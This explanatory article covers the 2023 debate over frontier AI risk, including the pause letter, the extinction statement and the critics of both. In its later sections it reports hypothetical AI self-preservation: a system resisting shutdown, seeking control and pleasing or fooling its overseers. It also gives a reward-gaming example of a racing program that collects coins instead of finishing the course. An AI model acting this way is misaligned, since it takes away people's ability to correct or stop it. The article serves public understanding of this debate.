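# Disagreement among experts and the public in 2023 over how seriously to take frontier AI risk

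## What people were disagreeing about

In 2023 scientists, company executives, politicians and the public argued openly about whether the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause a catastrophe, and what governments should do to prevent one. The dispute predated 2023, though few people outside the field had noticed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes several years of tension between researchers who studied the harm algorithms were already doing and researchers who worried about future machines.

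### Why the argument became public

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview meant to gather feedback (OpenAI, 2022). The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January, Reuters reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The estimate is rough because UBS based it on web traffic. According to UBS, TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years (Wodecki, 2023, *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*). People who had never read a paper on AI could now judge a language model by talking to it.

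GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score on a simulated bar exam as 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of human candidates, compared with 213, around the 10th percentile, for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a calculus exam for American high-school students, GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade, 1, and GPT-4 got a 4 out of 5. A sceptic could point to other results in the same table, where GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard problems from a programming practice site and did no better than GPT-3.5 on a graduate-admissions writing test. OpenAI also warned that the model still invented facts and made errors of reasoning.

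OpenAI's engineers had very accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They did this by fitting a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Here C is the computation spent on training and c is the error that no amount of computation removes. Particular abilities were much harder to forecast. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from autumn 2023, said that nobody could reliably predict which new skills a larger model would gain. This partly explains the alarm, since people could expect the next model to be better without knowing what it would be able to do. Outsiders also lacked basic facts about GPT-4, because OpenAI withheld its size, training data and training computation, citing competition and safety.

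More than 1,000 researchers and technologists soon signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training stronger systems. On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75, announced that he had left Google. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on neural networks, the technology underneath ChatGPT. He denied leaving in order to criticise Google, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He also left partly because of his age, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

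Hinton had changed his mind after comparing brains with machines. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton put the number of connections at about 100 trillion in a human brain and between half a trillion and a trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT. Yet he reckoned that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, and he inferred that machines might have the better learning method. They could also share what they learned almost instantly by copying it. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or further, but he dropped that estimate.

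Some of his fears concerned misuse, including fabricated images and text, manipulated elections and robot soldiers. He also feared loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Brown reports that he argued at a conference that week that someone will sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals. Because more control over the world helps with almost any goal, he reasoned, a capable system will adopt control as a subgoal. He concluded that a system much more intelligent than people, and familiar with everything they have written about manipulation, could then get them to act on its behalf.

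The evidence for these steps was uneven. Anyone could test the breadth of GPT-4's knowledge, but the claim about subgoals was reasoning about machines that nobody had built. The UK government noted that software agents running on 2023 models often got stuck in loops. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* quotes Hinton himself telling the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be". He had no remedy. He thought that stopping development might be rational, but that competition between companies and between countries made it unlikely.

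### The terms

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term, gives GPT-3 as an example; GPT-4 is another. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 policy paper, counts text gathered from across the web as broad data and weather records as narrow, but concedes that the concept may be too vague for a legal definition.

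Frontier AI was the British government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In 2023 these were mainly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The term excluded powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model no longer counts as frontier AI once better ones overtake it.

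An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it produces, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and let people use the model only through its own services. NTIA (2024), the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, studied the effects of publishing weights. Users can adapt the model to a neglected language or remove its safeguards. They can run it on their own machines, which protects private data but also prevents the developer from seeing misuse. The developer cannot take the weights back once they are published. NTIA therefore asked about marginal risk, the danger open weights add to what closed models and older tools such as search engines already make possible. In July 2024 it advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them.

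A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, above which legal duties apply. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 and required developers above it to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (U.S. Code, note). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. That figure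 was unchanged in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

Counting the operations used in training is useful because a regulator can estimate the number before training starts, and a company that cuts it will usually end up with a weaker model. But the number is a crude guide to danger. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the computation, and more efficient methods let later developers reach the same ability with less. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use thresholds to choose which models to examine, and evidence from the examination to decide what the developer must do.

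The harms in dispute fall into three kinds. Present harms are damage that AI already does, such as discrimination (for example, by hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants), fraud, disinformation and the unlicensed use of creative work. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale that falls short of extinction. A House of Lords committee set the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, which an amateur could reach by using a model's help to make and release a deadly virus. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, as in the last stage of Hinton's argument. People often called the first kind "short-term" and the last "long-term". Bristow and colleagues object to both labels, since discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future and serious failures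 of control might come within a decade.

### Four questions that people ran together

Expert estimates of the chance of an extreme outcome cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In the survey behind that paper, the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. Studying the subject may make people worry, but it is just as possible that worried people are the ones who study it.

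People disagreed about how soon a disaster could come. Someone who expects one in ten years, rather than a hundred, can't wait for better evidence before acting. Much of Hinton's change of mind was about timing.

Critics said that attention to extreme risk drew money, staff and officials' time away from present harms. They added that it suited the AI companies, because talk of extinction made their products look powerful and invited regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Some of the researchers alarmed about extreme risk denied that work on it competed with work on present harms. Bristow and colleagues also report a blunter reply, that working only on algorithmic harms is like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Part of this dispute can be measured by counting grants, news stories and laws.

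People disagreed about what governments should do. Governments could rely on existing law, require reports and tests, make developers get a licence before training or releasing certain models, or try to halt development. Supporters of proportionate regulation wanted the burden of any rule to match the likelihood and size of the harm it was meant to prevent, which is difficult when experts disagree so widely about the likelihood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof.

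Two invented people, Ruth and Daniel, both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 5%. Ruth thinks it could come within ten years, while Daniel expects nothing of the kind before 2070. They agree that every hour a minister spends on extinction is an hour lost to people whom hiring software treats unfairly. Daniel supports licensing now, even though he expects any catastrophe to be decades away, because a regulator takes many years to become competent and inspectors who test for weapons knowledge could also test for discrimination. Ruth opposes licensing, even though she thinks a catastrophe could come sooner, because she expects the largest companies to write the licence conditions and her distrust of those companies outweighs her fear of their models.

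A signature under a warning, or a percentage in a poll, usually answers one of these questions and leaves the rest open.

### Who was arguing

Some researchers, including Hinton, feared that people would fail to control machines more intelligent than themselves. Others, such as LeCun, were sceptical of extreme risk and thought it too remote from existing technology to guide policy. Researchers such as the linguist Emily Bender studied the harm AI was already doing to people and often regarded talk of extinction as a distraction. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of closed models sold access to their systems but kept the weights private, and several of their leaders asked for regulation of frontier AI. Advocates of open models and investors in young companies feared that such regulation would protect the leading firms. Governments wanted the investment but would also be held responsible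 for a disaster.

Many people belonged to more than one of these groups. LeCun was a sceptical researcher and also the chief AI scientist of Meta, which published the weights of its models. Hinton had spent years at one of the companies in the race he now thought nobody could stop. Some companies also fell into more than one group. NTIA lists Google and Microsoft among the firms that had released open weights, though not always for their most advanced models. Bristow and colleagues found that the supposedly opposed researchers of present harms and alarmed researchers backed many of the same policies and shared a low opinion of how seriously technology companies took their responsibilities.

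### The year in dates

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute publishes the open letter asking for a six-month pause.
- 1 May: Geoffrey Hinton announces his departure from Google.
- 16 May: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes licensing to a US Senate subcommittee.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
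- 14 June: The European Parliament votes for an AI Act with duties for foundation models.
- July: A House of Lords committee opens its inquiry into large language models.
- 18 July: Meta releases the weights of Llama 2.
- October: The research group AI Impacts surveys thousands of AI researchers.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
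- November: France, Germany and Italy press for codes of conduct in place of binding rules on foundation models.
- 8 December: European Union negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act.
- 2 February 2024: The House of Lords committee publishes its report.

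## The open letter asking for a six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. The letter is dated 22 March, but the press did not report it until about a week later. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The pause would not have required anyone to withdraw a product or give up AI research in general.

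During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside auditors would check compliance. Governments would set up regulators for AI, track the most capable systems and the largest stocks of computing power, introduce liability for harm and pay for safety research.

The signatories mainly objected that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate every job, or develop into minds that might replace humans and take control of civilisation. They also wanted developers to show good grounds for confidence in a powerful system before building it, and stronger grounds the larger its possible effects.

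The Future of Life Institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The organisers answered in the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause could cover training runs above some amount of computation. Even that limit would have been awkward to apply, because OpenAI had kept secret how much computation it had used to train GPT-4.

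About 1,100 people had signed by the first day of press coverage. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and the total later reached 31,810. Pranksters or opponents had added some fake names early on. The real signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The institute's staff had consulted both while writing the letter. The economist Daron Acemoglu, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and three research scientists at Google's DeepMind also signed. Elon Musk signed too, and according to Reuters his foundation was a major donor to the institute.

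### What the laboratories did

*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google made no comment on the first day. Anthropic said it was helpful that people were debating how to make AI safer, but made no commitments. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described AI development as "still charging ahead". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop them. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which no company could slow down alone.

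The letter may have done more for public debate. Axios credited it with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable, and pointed to worried voters, voluntary safety commitments at the White House and faster work on regulation in Europe and China. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT was spreading through offices and schools in the same months. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" and thought it had destroyed its backers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

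### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories what they had meant. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Because this was coursework with a small sample of people willing to talk to students, it is better evidence for the range of motives than for how common each was.

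Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter warned of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist whom the institute listed among its prominent signatories, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

The signatories mainly wanted to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner hoped to give companies cover for being cautious, and believed they had slowed down. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought it absurd to expect that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build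 human-level AI would let a group of ethicists stop them.

Many of their worries were about existing models. They mentioned convincing falsehoods, better phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnapping calls, emotional dependence on chatbots, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for people who screen violent content for technology companies, and critics of the letter shared this grievance. James Koppel, a software researcher, was worried about extinction and argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

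None of the respondents wanted to leave AI entirely to the market, but they agreed on little else about policy. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop its work. Vardi and Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, raised the possibility of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. A newspaper report that thousands of experts had signed a letter about losing control of civilisation could be accurate but still mislead readers about what those experts feared.

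### The objection that the letter fed hype

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They accused the institute of longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today, and argued that this ideology leads its followers to ignore actual victims. They said the letter ignored several harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media reproducing prejudice and polluting public information, and a few people gaining power in ways that harm everyone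 else.

They objected to hype about "powerful digital minds" because they thought it would lead the public to trust chatbots too much and blame the software for what its makers did. They wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for what the models produced.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks, but thought the letter focused on a futuristic version of each. The letter warned of floods of deliberate propaganda, but they argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign had always been getting people to see falsehoods, not producing them. They worried more about careless use. The news site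 CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. A pause on new models would not correct those articles or pay the artists whose work had been used to train image generators.

Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the signatories had asked for liability when AI hurts people and had mentioned propaganda and jobs. They were right that it contained nothing about discrimination, stolen artwork or badly paid workers. The Future of Life Institute replied that it also cared about present harms, including discrimination and the concentration of economic power, and had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them. It called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive".

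Bengio rejected the longtermist label. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that long-term risks are more uncertain the further away they are, and that harm to people alive today is much more tangible. He had signed the letter largely because he feared what people could do with such models, including manipulating elections. He also pointed out that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous.

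### The objection that a pause would fail or help rivals

Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer who ran an AI company, called the moratorium a "terrible idea" on the day the press reported it. He saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement, and he thought that governments halting technologies they did not understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. His first point is weakened by the signatories' own request that governments step in if the companies refused, so the disagreement was over whether governments should have that power.

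Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that anyone could contain the technology. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, and the know-how had already spread. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, in roughly the same class as GPT-3, could run on a 2020 laptop. That is a good argument against trying to recall small models, but the institute had asked only for a pause on new training runs for the most powerful models, which few companies could afford. Kapoor and Narayanan, however, thought new abilities and risks would come mainly from connecting existing models to other software, which a pause on training would not affect.

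Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a pause because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google boss Eric Schmidt says pause artificial intelligence research would benefit China* adds that he preferred to bring everyone together quickly to agree on guardrails. Spinellis made a similar point about commercial competition in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, noting that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would stop OpenAI from advancing while its competitors, some of them employers of signatories, kept improving their models up to that level.

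The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by being first to build a system they can't control. It cited the precedent of biologists in the 1970s, who halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) until a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on rules. Aguirre told Axios that Beijing already required approval for chatbots, which proved that a government could slow their release if it wanted to.

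The organisers' answer about time has a flaw, because they admitted in the same document that the coordination they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause short enough not to harm the leaders would therefore have been too short to achieve that coordination, and a longer one would have given rivals more time to catch up. Bengio's defence was less ambitious. He thought there was only a slim hope of persuading the companies, but that it was worth pursuing. He suspected that many people inside them wanted regulation, because the least cautious developers had held the advantage since ChatGPT.

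### The objection that the science did not support the fear

Some opponents of the pause thought losing control of AI was too unlikely to plan for. LeCun debated the pause with Ng online in April 2023, and argued in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* that anyone who expects a superintelligent system to run amok must suppose that people will be clever enough to build it but not clever enough to give it good objectives. He considered that combination very improbable. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng listed humanity losing control of runaway AI among the "unlikely scenarios" that doomsayers had used to frighten the public.

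The letter's evidence was also thin. The signatories cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper on early experiments with the model to support the statement that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Kapoor and Narayanan objected that a good score on an exam designed for people reveals little about how useful a model is at work. They remained sceptical, and two years later they were describing AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

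Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward, had signed the letter and disagreed with LeCun about objectives. He told Struckman and Kupiec that a designer specifies a goal without knowing in advance which behaviour will achieve it best, and so may have asked for the wrong thing. Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a program told to maximise its score in a racing game, which might drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. This problem occurs in small systems. LeCun doubted that designers would fail to correct it in a much more capable one, and nobody in 2023 could test this.

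Bengio said that he would probably not have signed a year earlier, and that the unexpected speed of progress had changed his mind. He argued that no expert could rule out catastrophic uses of present or future models. The institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but saw no natural law that would prevent it.

The philosopher Huw Price, another signatory, later defended this attitude in *Big bang, low bar*. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a sound reply to critics who dismiss a risk merely for being hypothetical, but it does not settle how much to do about a danger whose probability people can't agree on, or whether a pause is the right response.

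### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that science-fiction fears had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from real problems. *Nature* made the same criticism that June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors argued, in the text reproduced by the AI Now Institute, that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment in AI companies and lets executives dominate the discussion of regulation. Other critics later said the same of the British government's safety summit.

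Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this claim about public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

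Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms would be lower. Those ratings changed as follows.

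| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
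| Impact if they happen (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The only clear result is an increase in concern. The fall of 0.42 points in May is what the critics would have predicted, but it narrowly missed the 0.05 cut-off. It did not reappear in the larger June experiment, so chance is a reasonable explanation. However, the headlines may still have had an effect in Britain that the June experiment could not detect, because half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American.

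Participants also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whatever they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that campaigns focused on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

The experiments can't settle the larger dispute. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. More importantly, someone can give both extinction and discrimination the top rating, but a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose a subject, and a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. Hoes and Gilardi measured the concern of ordinary people, and the critics were at least as worried about ministers, funders and editors. Hoes summarized the findings in a University of Zurich statement,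 saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

*Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, concludes that attention to existential risk probably has not distracted from current harms. Members of that movement have paid for much of the work on extreme risk, so they have a stake in the answer. A convincing test would track grants, hearings and staff over several years and estimate how they would have changed without the talk of extinction.

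### More than two camps

Newspapers often presented the quarrel over the letter as a fight between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In a critique first published in December 2023, Bristow and colleagues described the stereotypes behind this picture in order to challenge them. According to these stereotypes, the ethics camp cares about social harms, blames society for them and thinks recent progress is mostly hype, while the safety camp cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype.

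Bristow and colleagues trace much of the real disagreement to different estimates of whether developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond anyone's control. People close to the safety stereotype think they will, while people close to the ethics stereotype consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disputes about urgency, money and proportionate regulation. It also causes some of the mistrust, because people who find the danger absurd will look for another motive in those who warn of it. The two sides also differ in their values, as the safety side tends to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while the ethics side gives priority to people who are already badly off.

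These differences do not divide people into two camps. People disagree separately about whether companies gain from talk of extinction, whether open-weight models are dangerous and whether intelligence can be measured, and they combine their answers in many ways. Security specialists, open-source programmers, investors and people in poorer countries have concerns that fit neither camp's stereotype. Winfield and Vardi signed a letter associated with one camp for reasons associated with the other. Kapoor and Narayanan attacked the same letter but accepted that somebody should think about AI's long-term effects.

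Bristow and colleagues fear that the stereotypes will become true if people keep repeating them. They point to climate change and Covid-19, where opinion hardened along group lines and made a common response harder. They recommend testing disputed claims where possible, as Hoes and Gilardi later did, and saying so publicly when one agrees with an opponent. They report that some researchers of present harms want those who warn of extinction to admit that such warnings benefit the companies, whether or not the danger is real. Bristow and colleagues agree that the companies benefit, since the warnings can draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. But two people who respect each other will still disagree about whether a six-month pause is worthwhile if one puts the risk of uncontrollable systems at one in ten and the other at one in a million.

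## The extinction statement and the scientists' debate

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning. The center is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. The warning's signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

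Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed by the chief executives Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlights signatories who wrote standard textbooks, including Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and Andrew Barto, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben, a US congressman and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. The press release also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

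This was a different group from the one behind the pause letter. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected a pause, but Microsoft's chief technology and science officers signed the new statement, as did two executives who led Google's AI policy work. The new statement was easier to sign because it did not call for a halt to anything.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the text short on purpose. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. People who disagreed about which dangers were likely, or about what to do, could all sign a 22-word statement, which gave them much less to dispute than the pause letter had. Hendrycks also thought that many researchers had voiced such fears only in private. The center lists "common knowledge" among its aims in the preamble to its *Statement on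 AI Risk*, meaning that worried experts should learn how many others were worried too.

The statement's drawback was its vagueness. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signatories had not described the risks, proposed a way to reduce them or named anyone to do it. Hendrycks did make clear that nobody was claiming ChatGPT or GPT-4 posed this danger. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who had helped push for the statement, told O'Brien that he saw many ways for things to go badly and was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk".

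### Those who stayed off the list

Neither LeCun nor the leaders of Meta signed. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had signed the pause letter but refused to sign this statement. He told the Taipei Times (2023) that he was not personally very concerned about extinction because "the scenarios are not that concrete". He did worry that people were building systems they could not control well. For example, someone might use AI to manipulate markets, and a government might blame the wrong country and start a war. Marcus also asked why the executives who had signed were working on AI at all if they really thought the risk was existential.

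Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that if the extinction statement's signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. If they thought the danger was further off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict, more urgent harms should come first. Lazar and colleagues added that people misusing AI would be able to cause any given disaster well before an AI system could cause it alone.

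The dilemma leaves out Bengio's view that a danger may be twenty years away and still need work now, if the work takes twenty years. He compared the danger to climate change, on which governments had done little for decades. The remark about misuse is stronger, though it changes which catastrophe should come first and gives no reason to ignore catastrophes.

Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-translation pioneer who had worked under Bengio, never signed letters like the extinction statement. In VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges ‘hero scientist’ narrative*, he says that a view about the future combines a guess at what is likely with a judgement of how bad it would be, and that both are partly subjective. He also disliked seeing Hinton and Bengio at the top of every letter, because it presented them as spokesmen for a field that thousands of people had built.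 Sanmay Das, a computer scientist at George Mason University, also doubted that AI belonged beside nuclear war. But in a discussion that AIhub (2023) published, he admitted that he questioned himself when people he greatly respected said it did. That seems about right for a reader who can't judge the technical case, since a signature from someone who knows the field is a reason to look harder at the arguments.

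In the same discussion, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University questioned the motives behind the year's two statements. He compared them to politicians' fundraising letters, because donors worried about extinction funded the organisations that issued them. VentureBeat reported that one such donor, Open Philanthropy, provided more than 90% of the Center for AI Safety's money. Dietterich thought the companies had their own motive, because rules about distant threats might keep out competitors. He exempted Hinton and Bengio, whom he considered sincere and possibly exploited by the others. Funding can explain why somebody organised a statement in May 2023, but it does little to explain why Hinton left Google.

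### The case for concern

The signatories had not explained how AI could cause extinction. On 22 June, at the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, four scientists publicly debated the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio defended it with Tegmark, the organiser of the pause letter. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. The moderator interviewed all four just before they went on stage, and in those interviews they explained their positions in more detail than their six-minute opening speeches allowed (Griffiths, 2023).

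Bengio reasoned that the brain is a biological machine, so people should eventually be able to build another machine that does what it does. He thought the models of 2023 had something like human intuition. Their answers were generally good but sometimes completely wrong, and they lacked the slower kind of thinking in which a person checks an idea before speaking. Researchers around the world were working on that gap, and he did not know whether closing it would take a few years or decades. Once they closed it, computers would also have the advantages of being able to read the whole internet and, as Hinton had pointed out, to copy what they learn to one another. Bengio had changed his mind about the danger because the latest gains had come from more data and computation, without any new science.

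A very capable machine would be harmless if its goals matched people's, but Bengio doubted that anyone knew how to make them match. Like Barto, he expected a designer's stated objective to differ from what the designer intended, and he thought the difference would matter in a powerful system. He cited economics and more than a decade of research on reinforcement learning as evidence that such mismatches are hard to avoid. Tegmark gave the example of people who cut down the rainforest for money and drove species extinct without having anything against them.

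People could still correct a badly chosen goal if the machine let them. Bengio thought it might not, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise its profits over ten years. If staff switch the system off in the second year, it will fail, so preventing them would serve the goal even though nobody mentioned survival. Bengio argued that a system might then adopt the subgoal of control, which Hinton had warned about in May, and might please or fool the people in charge.

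These claims together support the conclusion that AI could pose an existential risk, because a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason and the means to stop people from correcting it. Someone who rejects any one of the claims can reject that conclusion.

Misuse is a separate danger because it doesn't require an AI to disobey. Bengio mentioned it first when Griffiths asked him for the one thing the audience should remember. If many people can use a system more intelligent than themselves, some of them will give it terrible instructions. Tegmark imagined a mass shooter with an obedient superintelligent assistant. He also described a slower way to lose control that he thought people discussed too little. In this scenario, companies that use AI outcompete those that keep human managers, armies without human generals defeat armies with them, and people end up neither in charge nor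 economically necessary.

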